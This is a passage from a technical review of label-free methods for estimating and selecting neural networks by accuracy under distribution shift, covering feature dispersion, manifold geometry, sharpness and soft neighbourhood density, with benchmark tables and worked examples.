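*Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh et al., 2026) instead trains a small network to predict accuracy from measures of how far the target data differ from the source data. This predictor learns from many reference models with known accuracies on shifted data, then adjusts to a new model using labelled datasets. On five unseen image networks, its average error was 3.76 points. ATC had the largest error in the comparison, at 17.49 points. Averaging a network's known accuracies on the most similar labelled datasets gave an error of about 10 points. The predictor and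 the averaging method both use labelled shifted data, and ATC does not, so part of their advantage comes from having more information.

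## Geometry of representations and of the loss surface

NI uses only the classes that a network predicts, but other measures require access to the network's internals. Some describe its features, also called an embedding or a representation, which are the values just before the output layer. Others describe how the training loss changes when the weights change.

### How far apart the predicted classes lie

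The output layer is usually linear, so it works best when inputs from different classes have features that lie far apart. Blur and noise tend to push these groups together. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, measure this with the dispersion score. They group the target inputs by predicted class and calculate

S = log [Σⱼ mⱼ ‖μⱼ − μ̄‖² / (k − 1)]

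where mⱼ is the number of inputs in group j, μⱼ is the average of their features, μ̄ is the average over all target inputs, and k is the number of classes. The calculation runs the network once on each input and needs no source data.

Suppose a network labels two photographs "cat", with features (1, 0) and (3, 0), and labels two others "dog", with features (−1, 0) and (−3, 0). The group averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the overall average is (0, 0). Multiplying each group's size by the squared distance between its average and the overall average, then adding the results, gives 2 × 4 + 2 × 4 = 16, so S = log 16 = 2.77. If blur halves every feature, the sum falls to 4 and S falls to 1.39.

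Xie and colleagues motivate the score with a known limit on the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier could achieve with the given features. For two classes with shares p₁ and p₂ whose features lie a distance Δ apart,

Bayes error ≤ 2p₁p₂ / (1 + p₁p₂Δ)

With equally common classes, the limit is 25% at Δ = 4 and 12.5% at Δ = 12. This is a motivation, not a proof, because the network's output layer may do much worse than the best classifier. The limit also uses the true classes, whereas the score has to use the predicted ones.

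Xie and colleagues found that the distance between source and target features does not reliably predict accuracy. Two corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 had almost the same Fréchet distance from the source data (223.4 and 224.0), but a ResNet-50 classified 61% of one correctly and only 47% of the other. Features can move a long way without changing any predictions if the output layer is insensitive to the direction in which they move.

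The main experiment trained three networks on each of three source datasets and tested each network on many corrupted versions of that dataset's test images. The table gives averages over the three networks. ProjNorm, an earlier method, fine-tunes the network on source data and on target data and measures the distance between the resulting weights.

| Source data | Dispersion, R² | Dispersion, rho | ATC, R² | ATC, rho | ProjNorm, R² | ProjNorm, rho |
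|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.972 | 0.990 | 0.926 | 0.991 | 0.947 | 0.987 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.962 | 0.988 | 0.946 | 0.988 | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.970 | 0.987 | 0.693 | 0.921 | 0.972 | 0.984 |

On the two CIFAR datasets, ATC ranked the corrupted versions just as well as dispersion did, but dispersion was more linearly related to accuracy, which helps a user who wants to fit a line. ProjNorm had a higher R² than dispersion on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, although Xie and colleagues call their dispersion score superior. The dispersion score is clearly faster, taking about 11 seconds per CIFAR-10 test set compared with 326 for ProjNorm. It also still worked well with only 50 target images, whereas ProjNorm's performance fell sharply on small samples.

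The weights mⱼ matter when some classes are much more common than others. On unbalanced versions of corrupted CIFAR-100, removing them lowered R² for a ResNet-50 from 0.956 to 0.395. Xie and colleagues also tried grouping the features with K-means, a standard clustering method, instead of by predicted class, but this did worse, especially with many classes.

### Why dispersion ranks networks less well

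All of these tests compare datasets for one network at a time. When Yu and colleagues compared different networks on one dataset, the dispersion score seldom ranked them well. A possible reason, based on its formula, is that S depends on the scale of the features, which is fixed within one network but can differ between architectures for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Multiplying all of a network's features by 10 and dividing its output layer's weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but raises S by log 100, or 4.6. S also rises by 0.69 when the number of target examples doubles, so the datasets in a comparison should be the same size.

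The score also depends on how evenly the predictions cover the classes. With two classes, if a share q of the m inputs falls in one predicted class and the two group averages lie a distance d apart, the sum in the formula equals

m q(1 − q) d²

Dispersion is zero, its lowest possible score, when a network assigns every input to the same class. A network that has wrongly collapsed to one prediction therefore scores zero, which is consistent with the measure's good result on the Camelyon17 tissue slides. But a perfect classifier also scores zero on the photographs of blond men, because every image has the same correct label.

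The same formula may explain why dispersion worked on the chest X-rays of ill women in CheXpert. If most networks there recognise fewer than half of the ill women, as NI's reversed ranking suggested, networks with more evenly mixed predictions are also more accurate. Dispersion would then rank the networks correctly even if the more accurate ones had no better separated features.

Xie and colleagues found that the tightness of the groups (for example, how close the cats are to their average) had little to do with a ResNet-50's error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. This may be because a corruption that pushes the groups together can also shrink each of them. In the example above, blur halves the distances both within and between groups.

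In *Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction*, O'Brien, Wolfinger and colleagues (2023) build an embedding map of a network's feature space to predict how well the network will do in a new setting. In tests on classifying pedestrians, melanomas and animals, they found that their map had the best average performance among several recent predictors. They also report that it can model complex, non-linear structure, which the dispersion score loses by reducing each predicted class to its average. ODP-Bench did not include embedding maps, so this evidence comes only from the researchers who proposed them.

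### The shape of classes in the source data

Other measures use only source data, so a user can compute them before any target data exist. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, study the cloud of features a network produces for the source images of one class. They call this cloud, with the space between its points filled in, an object manifold. It differs from the data manifold of the earlier sections, which lies in input space and contains all the classes.

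They start by asking how easily a linear classifier can separate the clouds. Suppose one projects the features onto a few randomly chosen dimensions. If the clouds were far apart, they will probably remain separable, and if they nearly touched, they will probably overlap. The critical number N_crit is the smallest number of random dimensions in which the clouds stay separable at least half of the time. Chou and colleagues split it into three parts:

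N_crit = P · D_eff / [Ψ_eff (1 + R_eff⁻²)]

P is the number of classes. The effective dimension D_eff is roughly the number of directions in which a class varies, and the effective radius R_eff is the size of that variation relative to the class's distance from the origin. The effective utility Ψ_eff is between 0 and 1, and is low when a network has compressed its classes without making them easier to separate. It approaches 0 if each class shrinks to a single point.

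All three measures give more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes. For a random vector t, the method finds one such anchor point in each class. Averaging a class's anchor points over many random vectors gives its centre, and each anchor point's difference from the centre is its deviation. Let

- a be the squared length of t's projection onto the space spanned by the anchor points,
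- b be the squared length of its projection onto the space spanned by the deviations, and
- c be a version of b that is smaller when the deviations are small relative to the centres.

With E for the average over random vectors, the definitions are

D_eff = E[b] / P

R_eff = √(E[c] / E[b − c])

Ψ_eff = E[c] / E[a]

N_crit equals E[a], and 1 + R_eff⁻² equals E[b] / E[c]. Substituting these definitions into the formula gives E[a] on both sides, so the formula is an identity that divides separability into parts and implies nothing about shifted data.

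For two classes with D_eff = 10, R_eff = 1 and Ψ_eff = 0.9, N_crit is 20/1.8, or about 11. Halving the dimension lowers it to 5.6, and halving the radius instead lowers it to 4.4. A lower dimension thus makes the source classes easier to separate, but Chou and colleagues found that it is a bad sign for transfer to new classes.

### The CIFAR-10 sweep

The experiments used networks of several architectures trained on CIFAR-10, with four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds for each combination of architecture and optimiser. All the networks had a training accuracy above 99% and a test accuracy between 88% and 95%.

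Chou and colleagues then froze each network and trained a new linear output layer (a linear probe) on labelled images from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. They measured out-of-distribution performance as the probe's accuracy on further images of these new classes. The table summarises the correlations (Pearson's r) from their conference poster for 16 groups of networks, each with a single architecture, optimiser and set of new classes.

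| Measure on source test images | Lowest r | Highest r |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Effective utility | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Distance between images of one class | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Participation ratio, a simpler measure of dimension | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Effective radius | −0.93 | 0.38 |
| Source accuracy | −0.96 | 0.76 |

Higher effective dimension and utility correlated with better transfer in all 16 groups. Source accuracy correlated negatively with transfer in nine of them. Among VGG-19 networks trained with one optimiser, the correlation was −0.96, so networks that were more accurate on CIFAR-10 generally had less useful features for CIFAR-100.

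These comparisons are all between well-trained networks with similar source accuracy. Untrained networks also have a very high dimension, but their features generalise poorly. A user therefore needs to check source accuracy before looking for the highest dimension.

The results also concern a different task from estimating accuracy on unlabelled data. A linear probe learns from labelled examples of the new classes, so its accuracy depends on the information in the features and does not measure whether the original classifier still gives correct answers. Chou and colleagues also tested the original classifiers on corrupted CIFAR-10 images with the same ten classes. Source accuracy was the best predictor there, though not in every case, and the link between compression and poor performance did not hold.

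### Choosing between two releases of a network

To test their measures on networks that people use, Chou and colleagues took 20 architectures from PyTorch's public collection. Each comes with two sets of weights, v1 and v2, and v2 has the higher ImageNet accuracy. They predicted that one set would transfer better than the other if its effective dimension and effective utility were both higher by more than the measurement error. They checked the predictions with linear probes on nine datasets, including ones of flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

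One of the RegNet networks shows the expected pattern. Compared with its v1 weights, its v2 weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7%, but lowered the effective dimension from 11.35 to 9.19 and the utility from 0.935 to 0.908. The v1 weights did better on eight of the nine datasets, with a lead of 13.5 percentage points on cars.

Chou and colleagues report that 92 of 126 predictions (73%) were correct, compared with 37% for choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy. The paper's text refers to 15 architectures with a clear prediction, but its table shows 14, which matches the total of 126 at nine predictions for each. The poster includes the missing architecture, a ResNeXt with five of nine predictions correct, which brings the total to 97 of 135 (72%).

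The 37% seems to cover all 20 architectures, since 67 of 180 is 37.2% and no whole number out of 126 gives that figure. On the 14 architectures in the table, choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have been right in 41 of 126 comparisons, or 33%.

But a user who always chose v1 would have been right in the other 85, or 67%. The geometric measures were right in only seven more comparisons than this rule, all from a WideResNet, the one architecture for which they indicated v2. The comparisons are also far from independent. Eight of the 14 architectures are RegNets, and if their v2 weights come from similar training recipes, much of the result may reflect one change of recipe. The test is good evidence that higher ImageNet accuracy can go with worse transfer, but weaker evidence that effective dimension and utility can be used to identify when this happens.

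Large vision transformers did not fit the pattern. The prediction was right on one of nine datasets for ViT-H and four of nine for ViT-L. For the transformers, v1 is the model with only a new linear layer fitted to ImageNet, and v2 is the model after the whole network was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning lowered the effective dimension of ViT-L from 9.56 to 6.49, yet its accuracy on aircraft rose from 45.5% to 55.8%. The prediction was right on seven datasets for the smaller ViT-B, but its two versions differed from those of the convolutional networks in the same way as the larger transformers' did, so the comparison doesn't show whether size, architecture or the kind of fine-tuning caused the failures.

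Chou and colleagues also tried participation ratio, distance within classes and several other measures, alone and in pairs. All were right between 62% and 76% of the time, about as often as the chosen pair, and the researchers do not claim to have found the best measure.

### Graphs of neighbouring features

Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen (2026), in *TopoGeoScore*, also use only labelled source data, but most of their tests keep the original classes. They want to choose among checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different points in training. For each checkpoint, they take the features of 100 source images per class and scale each feature vector to length 1. They connect two images of a class if each is among the other's ten nearest neighbours. This gives one graph per class, from which they compute three signals.

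The signal for global complexity is the sum of the logarithms of the positive eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that records which points are connected and how strongly. For four points with equally strong connections, the sum is 0.41 if the points form a chain, 0.86 if every point connects to every other, and 1.39 if they form two separate pairs. Lower values count as better, so a class scores worse if it has broken into pieces, but also if it has redundant connections.

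Local regularity is the average Ollivier–Ricci curvature of the connections:

κ(u, v) = 1 − W₁(μᵤ, μᵥ) / d(u, v)

Here μᵤ is the distribution of endpoints of a short random walk from point u, W₁ is the smallest average distance its probability mass must move to turn it into μᵥ, and d is the distance between u and v. If d is 1 and W₁ is 0.7, the curvature is 0.3. Curvature is positive when the neighbourhoods of two points are closer together than the points themselves.

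The topological signal, Ω, summarises loops and gaps in the graph. Hazratian and colleagues express each signal relative to the other checkpoints, as a number of standard deviations above or below their average, and write the results as z_T, z_κ and z_Ω. The score is

s = w₁z_T − w₂z_κ + w₃z_Ω + w₄Δ + w₅z_ΩΔ, with Δ = |z_T + z_κ|

Lower scores are better. Δ is large when the global and local signals disagree, and none of the weights may be negative.

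The method sets the score's weights without target data by training them to meet two conditions. Rotating all the features or adding slight noise, which preserves their geometry, should leave the score almost unchanged. Shuffling the class labels, which destroys the structure, should make the score worse by at least 0.5. Training doesn't use accuracy, so any link between the score and accuracy has to come from the signals themselves.

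The main test uses 21 checkpoints, saved every ten epochs (passes through the training data) during a single training run of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The ideal rho is −1, because lower scores should mean higher accuracy.

| Score | Rho, CIFAR-10.1 | Rho, corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full TopoGeoScore | −0.945 | −0.641 |
| Global complexity alone | −0.913 | −0.629 |
| Three signals with fixed weights | −0.904 | −0.622 |

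Both the full score and global complexity alone picked the most accurate checkpoint. The gain from the learned combination is small for 21 checkpoints from one run. These checkpoints are also an easy test, because a network usually improves on both source and shifted images as it trains. The epoch number might therefore rank them well too, but the main comparison includes neither the epoch number nor source accuracy.

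The 105 points for corrupted images come from the same 21 checkpoints at five levels of severity. Each checkpoint's score depends only on source data, so it is the same at every level and cannot account for the differences between levels. This partly explains the weaker correlation.

A further experiment on these images shows why a user should not rely on rho alone. When Hazratian and colleagues dropped the requirement that harmless changes leave the score unchanged, rho was still −0.645, but the top-ranked choice was 22 percentage points less accurate than the best one. When they instead dropped the requirement about harmful changes, the weights shrank almost to zero, but the ranking hardly changed and the top choice was still the best.

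Hazratian and colleagues also tested five versions of a ConvNeXt on corrupted ImageNet photographs and five language models on HANS, a test of sentence pairs. They treat these results as supporting evidence because each group has only five models. They acknowledge that no source-only score can detect a shift that isn't reflected in the source features. Like the scores in the 2020 competition, theirs cannot adjust its ranking to the target data.

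### Whether compression helps or hurts

Ng and colleagues expected networks to generalise better if they ignore irrelevant changes to an input, and argued that such networks represent inputs with fewer dimensions. Chou and colleagues, however, found that networks whose classes have fewer effective dimensions transfer worse. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) gives a bound in which lower-dimensional features lead to a smaller gap between training and test error, which also seems to conflict with Chou and colleagues' finding.

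The main term of that bound shrinks with the number of training examples n roughly as n^(−1/d), where d is the dimension of the features. With 50,000 examples, this factor is 0.34 for d = 10 and 0.58 for d = 20. But the bound compares a sample with the distribution it came from, so it applies to new data from the source distribution and not to shifted data.

The studies measure different things, as the table shows.

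| Property | Where researchers measure it | Performance of interest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for altered copies of one input | target data | original classes, shifted inputs | usually goes with higher accuracy, with serious exceptions |
| Low effective dimension of a class | source data | new classes, with a labelled probe | goes with lower accuracy |
| Tight groups of features | target data | original classes, corrupted inputs | little relation to accuracy |
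| Low dimension of the features | source data | original classes, no shift | gives a smaller theoretical gap |

An example shows how invariance can help while compression hurts. Suppose three networks classify photographs as "dog" or "cat". Network A's features record the species and breed, while Network B's features record only the species. Network C's features record the species and the animal's position in the picture, and its predictions sometimes change when the animal moves.

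A and B both have perfect NI under small shifts of the image. But A's features for dogs vary by breed, whereas B's are the same for every dog. A linear probe can therefore learn to recognise breeds from A's features but not from B's, although both networks may be equally good at telling dogs from cats in blurred photographs. C's features for dogs vary as much as A's, but its extra dimension records position, which doesn't help to recognise breeds and makes its predictions less stable. So a network can be invariant without being over-compressed, and a high-dimensional representation is useful only if the extra dimensions hold information that the new task needs.

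The two can still conflict in practice. Training on images with altered colours could raise a network's NI while removing information that a later task needs. Colour may not matter for telling a car from a dog, but it helps distinguish two species of flower. Chou and colleagues name augmentation as one of the usual differences between v1 and v2 weights, so it may partly explain why v2 often transferred worse. Testing this would require measuring NI and effective dimension on the same networks, which neither Chou and colleagues nor Ng and colleagues did.

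The finding about new classes is no reason to distrust NI for estimating accuracy on the original classes. It is also no reason to prefer the network with the highest effective dimension for that purpose, since effective dimension did not predict accuracy on corrupted images.

### Flat and sharp minima

The remaining measures concern a network's weights. Training searches for weights w with a low loss L(w), which one can picture as a low point in a landscape. Sharpness is how much the loss can rise when the weights change slightly:

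sharpness = max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

Near a minimum, sharpness is about ½r²λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. With r = 0.1, sharpness is 0.02 if λ is 4 and 0.5 if λ is 100. A common argument is that the loss surface for new data is a slightly displaced copy of the training loss surface, so at a flat minimum the loss would rise only a little.

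One problem is that sharpness can change while the function stays the same. Consider a network with two weights that outputs w₁w₂x and has the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give the output x, but the sharpness λ is 4 at the first pair and about 200 at the second. Researchers have therefore proposed versions of sharpness that don't change when one rescales the weights in this way.

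Even these versions did poorly in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023). Sharpness had a clearly positive correlation with generalisation in some narrow groups of models, such as ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with one combination of augmentations and mixup, but the correlation disappeared when all the models were compared together. It was also much weaker for vision transformers, even among models with similar augmentation. The paper concludes that the value of flatness depends on the data, the type of model and whether training starts from random or pretrained weights, and warns against general claims that flatter minima generalise better.

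Traditional sharpness-based bounds apply to new data from the source distribution. *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness* (2024) extends the approach to shifted data. One step of its argument bounds a robustness term by an expression that grows with the size of the Hessian, so a flatter minimum gives a smaller upper bound. This suggests why flatness might help under a shift, but it does not show that the flatter of two networks is more accurate, since the bounds may be loose for both.

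Vedantam and colleagues tested a related quantity under actual shifts. They trained roughly 12,000 classifiers on photographs and drawings in several styles, on photographs from several collections, and on rotated handwritten digits, drawing 100 random combinations of training settings for each choice of training domains. Classical theory explained little about these classifiers, so the researchers looked for other measures that might do better. They split the target data in half, computed the measures on one half without labels, and counted errors on the other.

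One of the better predictors involved the Fisher information, which describes how much a network's output probabilities change when its weights change slightly. For a network that fits its data well, the Fisher information is close to the Hessian of the loss, so it is related to sharpness. Sharpness in its usual form describes only the training data, but one can compute the Fisher information on unlabelled target inputs because it uses the network's predicted probabilities in place of labels.

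Vedantam and colleagues also found fairly strong predictors among measures of the input and output, including the norm of the Jacobian (the smoothness measure described earlier), a mixup-based criterion, and the entropy of the predictions. The Jacobian result supports the general idea behind NI, that smoothness around an input is related to accuracy.

Vedantam and colleagues also found that the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between source and target features, was a good predictor. Xie and colleagues had found it unreliable. For one network, two corrupted datasets had nearly equal discrepancies (87.6 and 88.4), but the network's accuracy was 66.5% on one and 47.7% on the other. The two results may be compatible, because Xie and colleagues compared datasets for a single network, whereas Vedantam and colleagues compared thousands of networks.

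Vedantam and colleagues found that source accuracy predicted target accuracy well, but that networks with the same source accuracy still differed considerably on the target data. They looked for further measures to explain these differences.

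## Whether the scores add to source accuracy and survive selection

A user with labelled source data already has source accuracy as a predictor of target accuracy, so a geometric score is worth computing only if it adds information. The score must also stay informative when used to pick or train a network, because choosing the highest score favours networks whose accuracy it overestimates.

### Source accuracy as a predictor

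*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) found that networks with higher source accuracy also tended to have higher target accuracy, across many network types and shifts. On such shifts, any score that reflects a network's general quality will correlate with target accuracy, even if it measures nothing specific to the target data.

ATC and DoC return exactly the source accuracy when applied to the source data, so if a shift hardly changes the networks' confidence, they rank networks in almost the same order as source accuracy does. This may be why ATC reached a rho of 0.993 on ImageNetV2. NI uses no source labels, so it can track source accuracy only if more stable networks are also more accurate in general. Even if NI did no more than track source accuracy, it would be useful to someone who has no source data.

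A network has only one source accuracy, so source accuracy can distort comparisons between networks but not comparisons between datasets for the same network. NI, however, did poorly at comparing text datasets for a single network.

### The test for confounding

The direct test is to compare only networks with nearly the same source accuracy and check whether the score still orders them by target accuracy. With too few such networks, one can calculate a partial correlation instead. Let τ_st be the correlation between score and target accuracy, τ_sa between score and source accuracy, and τ_at between source and target accuracy. Then

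partial τ = (τ_st − τ_sa τ_at) / √[(1 − τ_sa²)(1 − τ_at²)]

NI's average τ_st of 0.768 on the CIFAR-type sets doesn't show whether NI adds anything to source accuracy, because that also depends on τ_at and τ_sa. Suppose that τ_at is 0.9 on these sets. If τ_sa is 0.75, the partial correlation is 0.32 and NI adds something, whereas if τ_sa is 0.85, the partial correlation is 0.01 and NI adds almost nothing.

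Errors in measuring source accuracy weaken the test. With 10,000 source test images and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points. Networks with the same measured accuracy may therefore differ slightly in true accuracy, and a score could reflect that difference.

The largest comparisons of NI do not show whether it adds information beyond source accuracy. Ng and colleagues compared NI mainly with ATC, and Yu and colleagues did not include source accuracy among the ten scores they tested. Chou and colleagues came closest to a direct test by comparing networks with nearly the same source accuracy, but they tested measures of class manifolds, not NI, on new classes.

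Studies of networks adapted to a target dataset include source accuracy more often. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) includes it among five existing selection methods, and the three studies of adapted networks described below use it as a baseline.

### When higher source accuracy is misleading

A score would be most useful where source accuracy is a poor guide to target accuracy. Suppose an animal's shape indicates the right class in 80% of both source and target photographs, while the background does so in 90% of source photographs but only 30% of target photographs. A user who chooses by source accuracy would pick a network that relies on the background, with 30% target accuracy, over one that relies on shape, with 80%.

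Teney and colleagues, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, showed that such reversals occur in real data. They argue that earlier studies could miss them by testing a biased selection of models. For example, if every network in a pool relies on the background to a similar degree, none of them will have lower source accuracy but higher target accuracy than the others.

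*Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal et al., 2024) found that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label, can make source and target accuracy negatively correlated.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) argues that a benchmark on which source and target accuracy rise together is a poor test of reliance on spurious correlations, because a shift that broke those correlations should also stop the two accuracies from rising together. A score that does well on such benchmarks may therefore never have been tested on the problem users need it for.

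NI did badly on all three subpopulation datasets in ODP-Bench, so it is not an obvious remedy for spurious correlations. It is more promising for noisy labels, because memorising them can lower both NI and accuracy. Testing this would require measuring NI on networks for which noise has reversed the usual positive correlation between source and shifted accuracy.

### Why selection is harder than correlation

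A score can correlate strongly with accuracy and still select a poor network. Suppose a score ranks 990 of 1,000 networks perfectly by accuracy but gives its ten highest values to the ten least accurate networks. Spearman's rho is still 0.94, yet a user who picks the highest-scoring network gets one of the ten worst.

This problem is common in unsupervised domain adaptation, in which a network trains on labelled source data and unlabelled target data together. A typical method minimises

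source loss + λ × adaptation loss

where the adaptation loss may, for example, push source and target features closer together. Someone has to choose λ, other settings and the moment to stop training, all without target labels. A bad choice can leave the network less accurate on the target data than it was before adaptation.

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, use a weighted Spearman correlation. It gives more weight to networks with a high score or a high accuracy, so an inaccurate network with a high score lowers the correlation more. In one of their tests, which adapted networks from photographs to artworks, scoring networks by the low entropy of their softmax output gave an ordinary Spearman correlation of 0.845 but a weighted one of 0.247. Networks with accuracies from 40% to 70% all had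 roughly the same score in that test.

### Soft neighbourhood density

*Tune it the Right Way* (Saito, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced a selection score called soft neighbourhood density (SND). Unlike NI, which is computed from altered copies of one input, SND measures how a network groups different target inputs. The assumption is that inputs with similar outputs belong to the same class, so a well-adapted network should place them in dense groups.

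For n target inputs, let fᵢ be the softmax output for input i, scaled to length 1. The similarity of two inputs is the dot product Sᵢⱼ = fᵢ · fⱼ. A second softmax, over all the other inputs, turns the similarities into shares:

Pᵢⱼ = exp(Sᵢⱼ/t) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(Sᵢₖ/t)

Saito and colleagues set the temperature t to 0.05, which makes the shares of dissimilar inputs very small. SND is the average entropy of the shares:

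SND = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ

It is high when each input has many equally close neighbours, and the user picks the network with the highest value.

Suppose the target data are 50 photographs of cats and 50 of dogs, and a network is fully confident about every one. A correctly classified cat has 49 identical neighbours, so its entropy is log 49, or 3.89. The table compares four networks.

| Predictions | Accuracy | SND |
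|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100% | 3.89 |
| Dogs correct, half of the cats called "fox" | 75% | 3.53 |
| Cats correct, half of the dogs called "cat" | 75% | 4.02 |
| Every animal called "cat" | 50% | 4.60 |

SND correctly scores the first network above the second, which splits the cats into two groups. But it scores the third above the first, because moving dogs into the cat group makes that group larger. The fourth network makes the same prediction for every input and gets the highest possible score.

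For fully confident networks, a simple approximation explains this. If qⱼ is the share of inputs predicted to be in class j,

SND ≈ log n + Σⱼ qⱼ log qⱼ

The sum is the negative entropy of the predicted class shares, so SND rises as the predictions concentrate in a few classes. Anything else SND can detect must come from inputs the network is unsure about. A network that gives the same uncertain output for every input also gets the highest score.

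Saito and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses. An untrained network is easy to recognise because it performs poorly on the source data, but a collapsed one may not be. The researchers trained networks to classify source images correctly while putting every target image in one class. These networks had a much higher SND than an unadapted one, and their source accuracy did not fall. The other scores they tried also failed to identify the unadapted network as the best.

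### The first results

Saito and colleagues tuned four adaptation methods in their main experiments, choosing among four or five values of one setting and among checkpoints. The table gives the average target accuracy of the chosen networks, in percent. Source loss is the loss on labelled source images, and the last column gives the accuracy of the best available choice.

| Target data | Source loss | Entropy | SND | Best available |
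|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same classes as source, Office and OfficeHome | 71.1 | 71.9 | 74.3 | 75.5 |
| Same classes as source, VisDA and DomainNet | 65.1 | 64.9 | 65.8 | 67.2 |
| Only some of the source classes, OfficeHome | 62.7 | 60.1 | 66.0 | 67.3 |

SND was the best label-free choice in each group, although its lead on VisDA and DomainNet was small. The averages in the first row do not quite match the 16 individual results that Saito and colleagues list. In those results, SND leads source loss by 2.4 points instead of 3.2.

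SND's advantage was especially clear in one experiment on OfficeHome, a collection of photographs and artworks of everyday objects. The adaptation method aligned the target images with the source classes, although the target data contained only some of those classes. Choosing by entropy gave a network whose predictions were confident but only 35.1% accurate, while choosing by SND gave one that was 70.8% accurate. The approximation above suggests that SND did better because wrong alignment spreads target images over classes absent from the target data, which makes the predicted shares more even and lowers SND.

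Source loss may have been at a disadvantage in these experiments because Saito and colleagues measured it on only three images per class, but they report that adding more images helped little.

### A million checkpoints

Musgrave and colleagues tested SND on a much wider range of networks. They trained ten adaptation algorithms on each of 31 pairs of source and target data, using 100 random settings per algorithm, and saved 20 checkpoints per run. They tried two choices of feature layer for 19 of the pairs, which brought the total to a million checkpoints.

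The table compares SND with several other scores by their average weighted Spearman correlation with target accuracy. Deep embedded validation (DEV) weights the loss on each source image by how closely the image resembles the target data, and DEVN is a version that keeps the weights from producing extreme values. ClassAMI groups the network's features by K-means clustering and measures how well the groups match the predicted classes.

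| Score | Office and OfficeHome, 18 pairs | DomainNet, 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 0.867 | 0.755 |
| DEVN, on features | 0.812 | 0.602 |
| ClassAMI, source and target images | 0.759 | 0.782 |
| ClassAMI, target images only | −0.213 | −0.464 |
| Nuclear norm, target images | 0.570 | 0.826 |
| Low entropy, target images | 0.444 | 0.648 |
| SND, softmax outputs, t = 0.05 | −0.813 | −0.870 |

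SND came last by a wide margin. Networks with high SND were usually among the least accurate, and the other eight versions that Musgrave and colleagues tried also had strong negative correlations with accuracy.

The results probably differ from the original ones because the pools of candidate models were different. Saito and colleagues tried a few values near each method's default. Musgrave and colleagues drew learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1 and source-loss weights from anywhere between 0 and 1, so their pool likely contains many badly trained networks. If these networks collapsed or gave nearly the same output for every image, SND would rate them highest. SND may still be useful for the easier task of choosing among a few sensible settings.

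Source accuracy was the best score on Office and OfficeHome, and the best on average for six of the ten algorithms. But it failed systematically on DomainNet, where it ranked most checkpoints correctly and yet put the unadapted network first, because adaptation can lower source accuracy while raising target accuracy. For DANN, a form of the domain-adversarial training described earlier, selecting by source accuracy would in effect have kept the unadapted network, with an average target accuracy of 50.3%. The five best DANN runs for each pair averaged 57.2%.

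Scores computed on target data can provide information beyond source accuracy. With MCC as the adaptation method, selecting networks by ClassAMI gave an average accuracy of 60.9% on DomainNet, compared with 61.6% when selecting them using target labels.

### Scores that training has optimised

Training a network to improve a score can also weaken the score's link with accuracy. One of the ten algorithms, batch nuclear-norm maximisation (BNM), trains networks to maximise the nuclear norm of their predictions, which is high when the predictions are confident and spread over the classes. Musgrave and colleagues also used this norm as a selection score, so their results show how it performs on networks trained to maximise it.

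On Office and OfficeHome, the nuclear norm had a weighted correlation of 0.924 with accuracy among networks trained with ATDOC, an algorithm that uses pseudolabels, but only 0.432 among networks trained with BNM. The correlation for source accuracy was similar in both groups, at 0.895 and 0.872, so the BNM networks were not simply harder to rank.

However, the nuclear norm's correlation was even lower, at 0.381, among networks trained with BSP, an algorithm with a different loss, so direct optimisation is not the only thing that can weaken the correlation. Musgrave and colleagues did not test NI. The closest evidence on NI is the earlier comparison of ResNets trained with and without flip and crop, which showed no clear sign of inflated scores.

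### Combining scores and checking class balance

The scores can be used alongside other checks. Source accuracy can screen out badly trained networks, and the share of predictions in each class can reveal when a network has collapsed to predicting mostly a few classes.

Salvador, Fatras and colleagues (2022), in *A Reproducible and Realistic Evaluation of Partial Domain Adaptation Methods*, combined SND with source accuracy on target data that contained only some of the source classes. They discarded every run whose source accuracy was below 90% of the unadapted network's, then picked the remaining run with the highest SND. When they picked by SND alone, most of the chosen runs had failed, and the chosen networks' average accuracy was 18.5%. Discarding runs first improved the choice in seven of eight cases and raised the average to 55.0%. In one case, accuracy rose from 0.8% to 52.8%.

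Salvador and colleagues then compared selection methods across six adaptation methods, using the screen for the three whose training had often failed. The averages below, in percent, are calculated from their published accuracies.

| Selection method | OfficeHome | VisDA |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 64.7 | 59.7 |
| DEV | 60.7 | 58.2 |
| Low entropy | 67.4 | 57.0 |
| SND | 65.0 | 60.8 |
| 100 random target labels | 70.0 | 70.6 |
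| All target labels | 71.7 | 71.6 |

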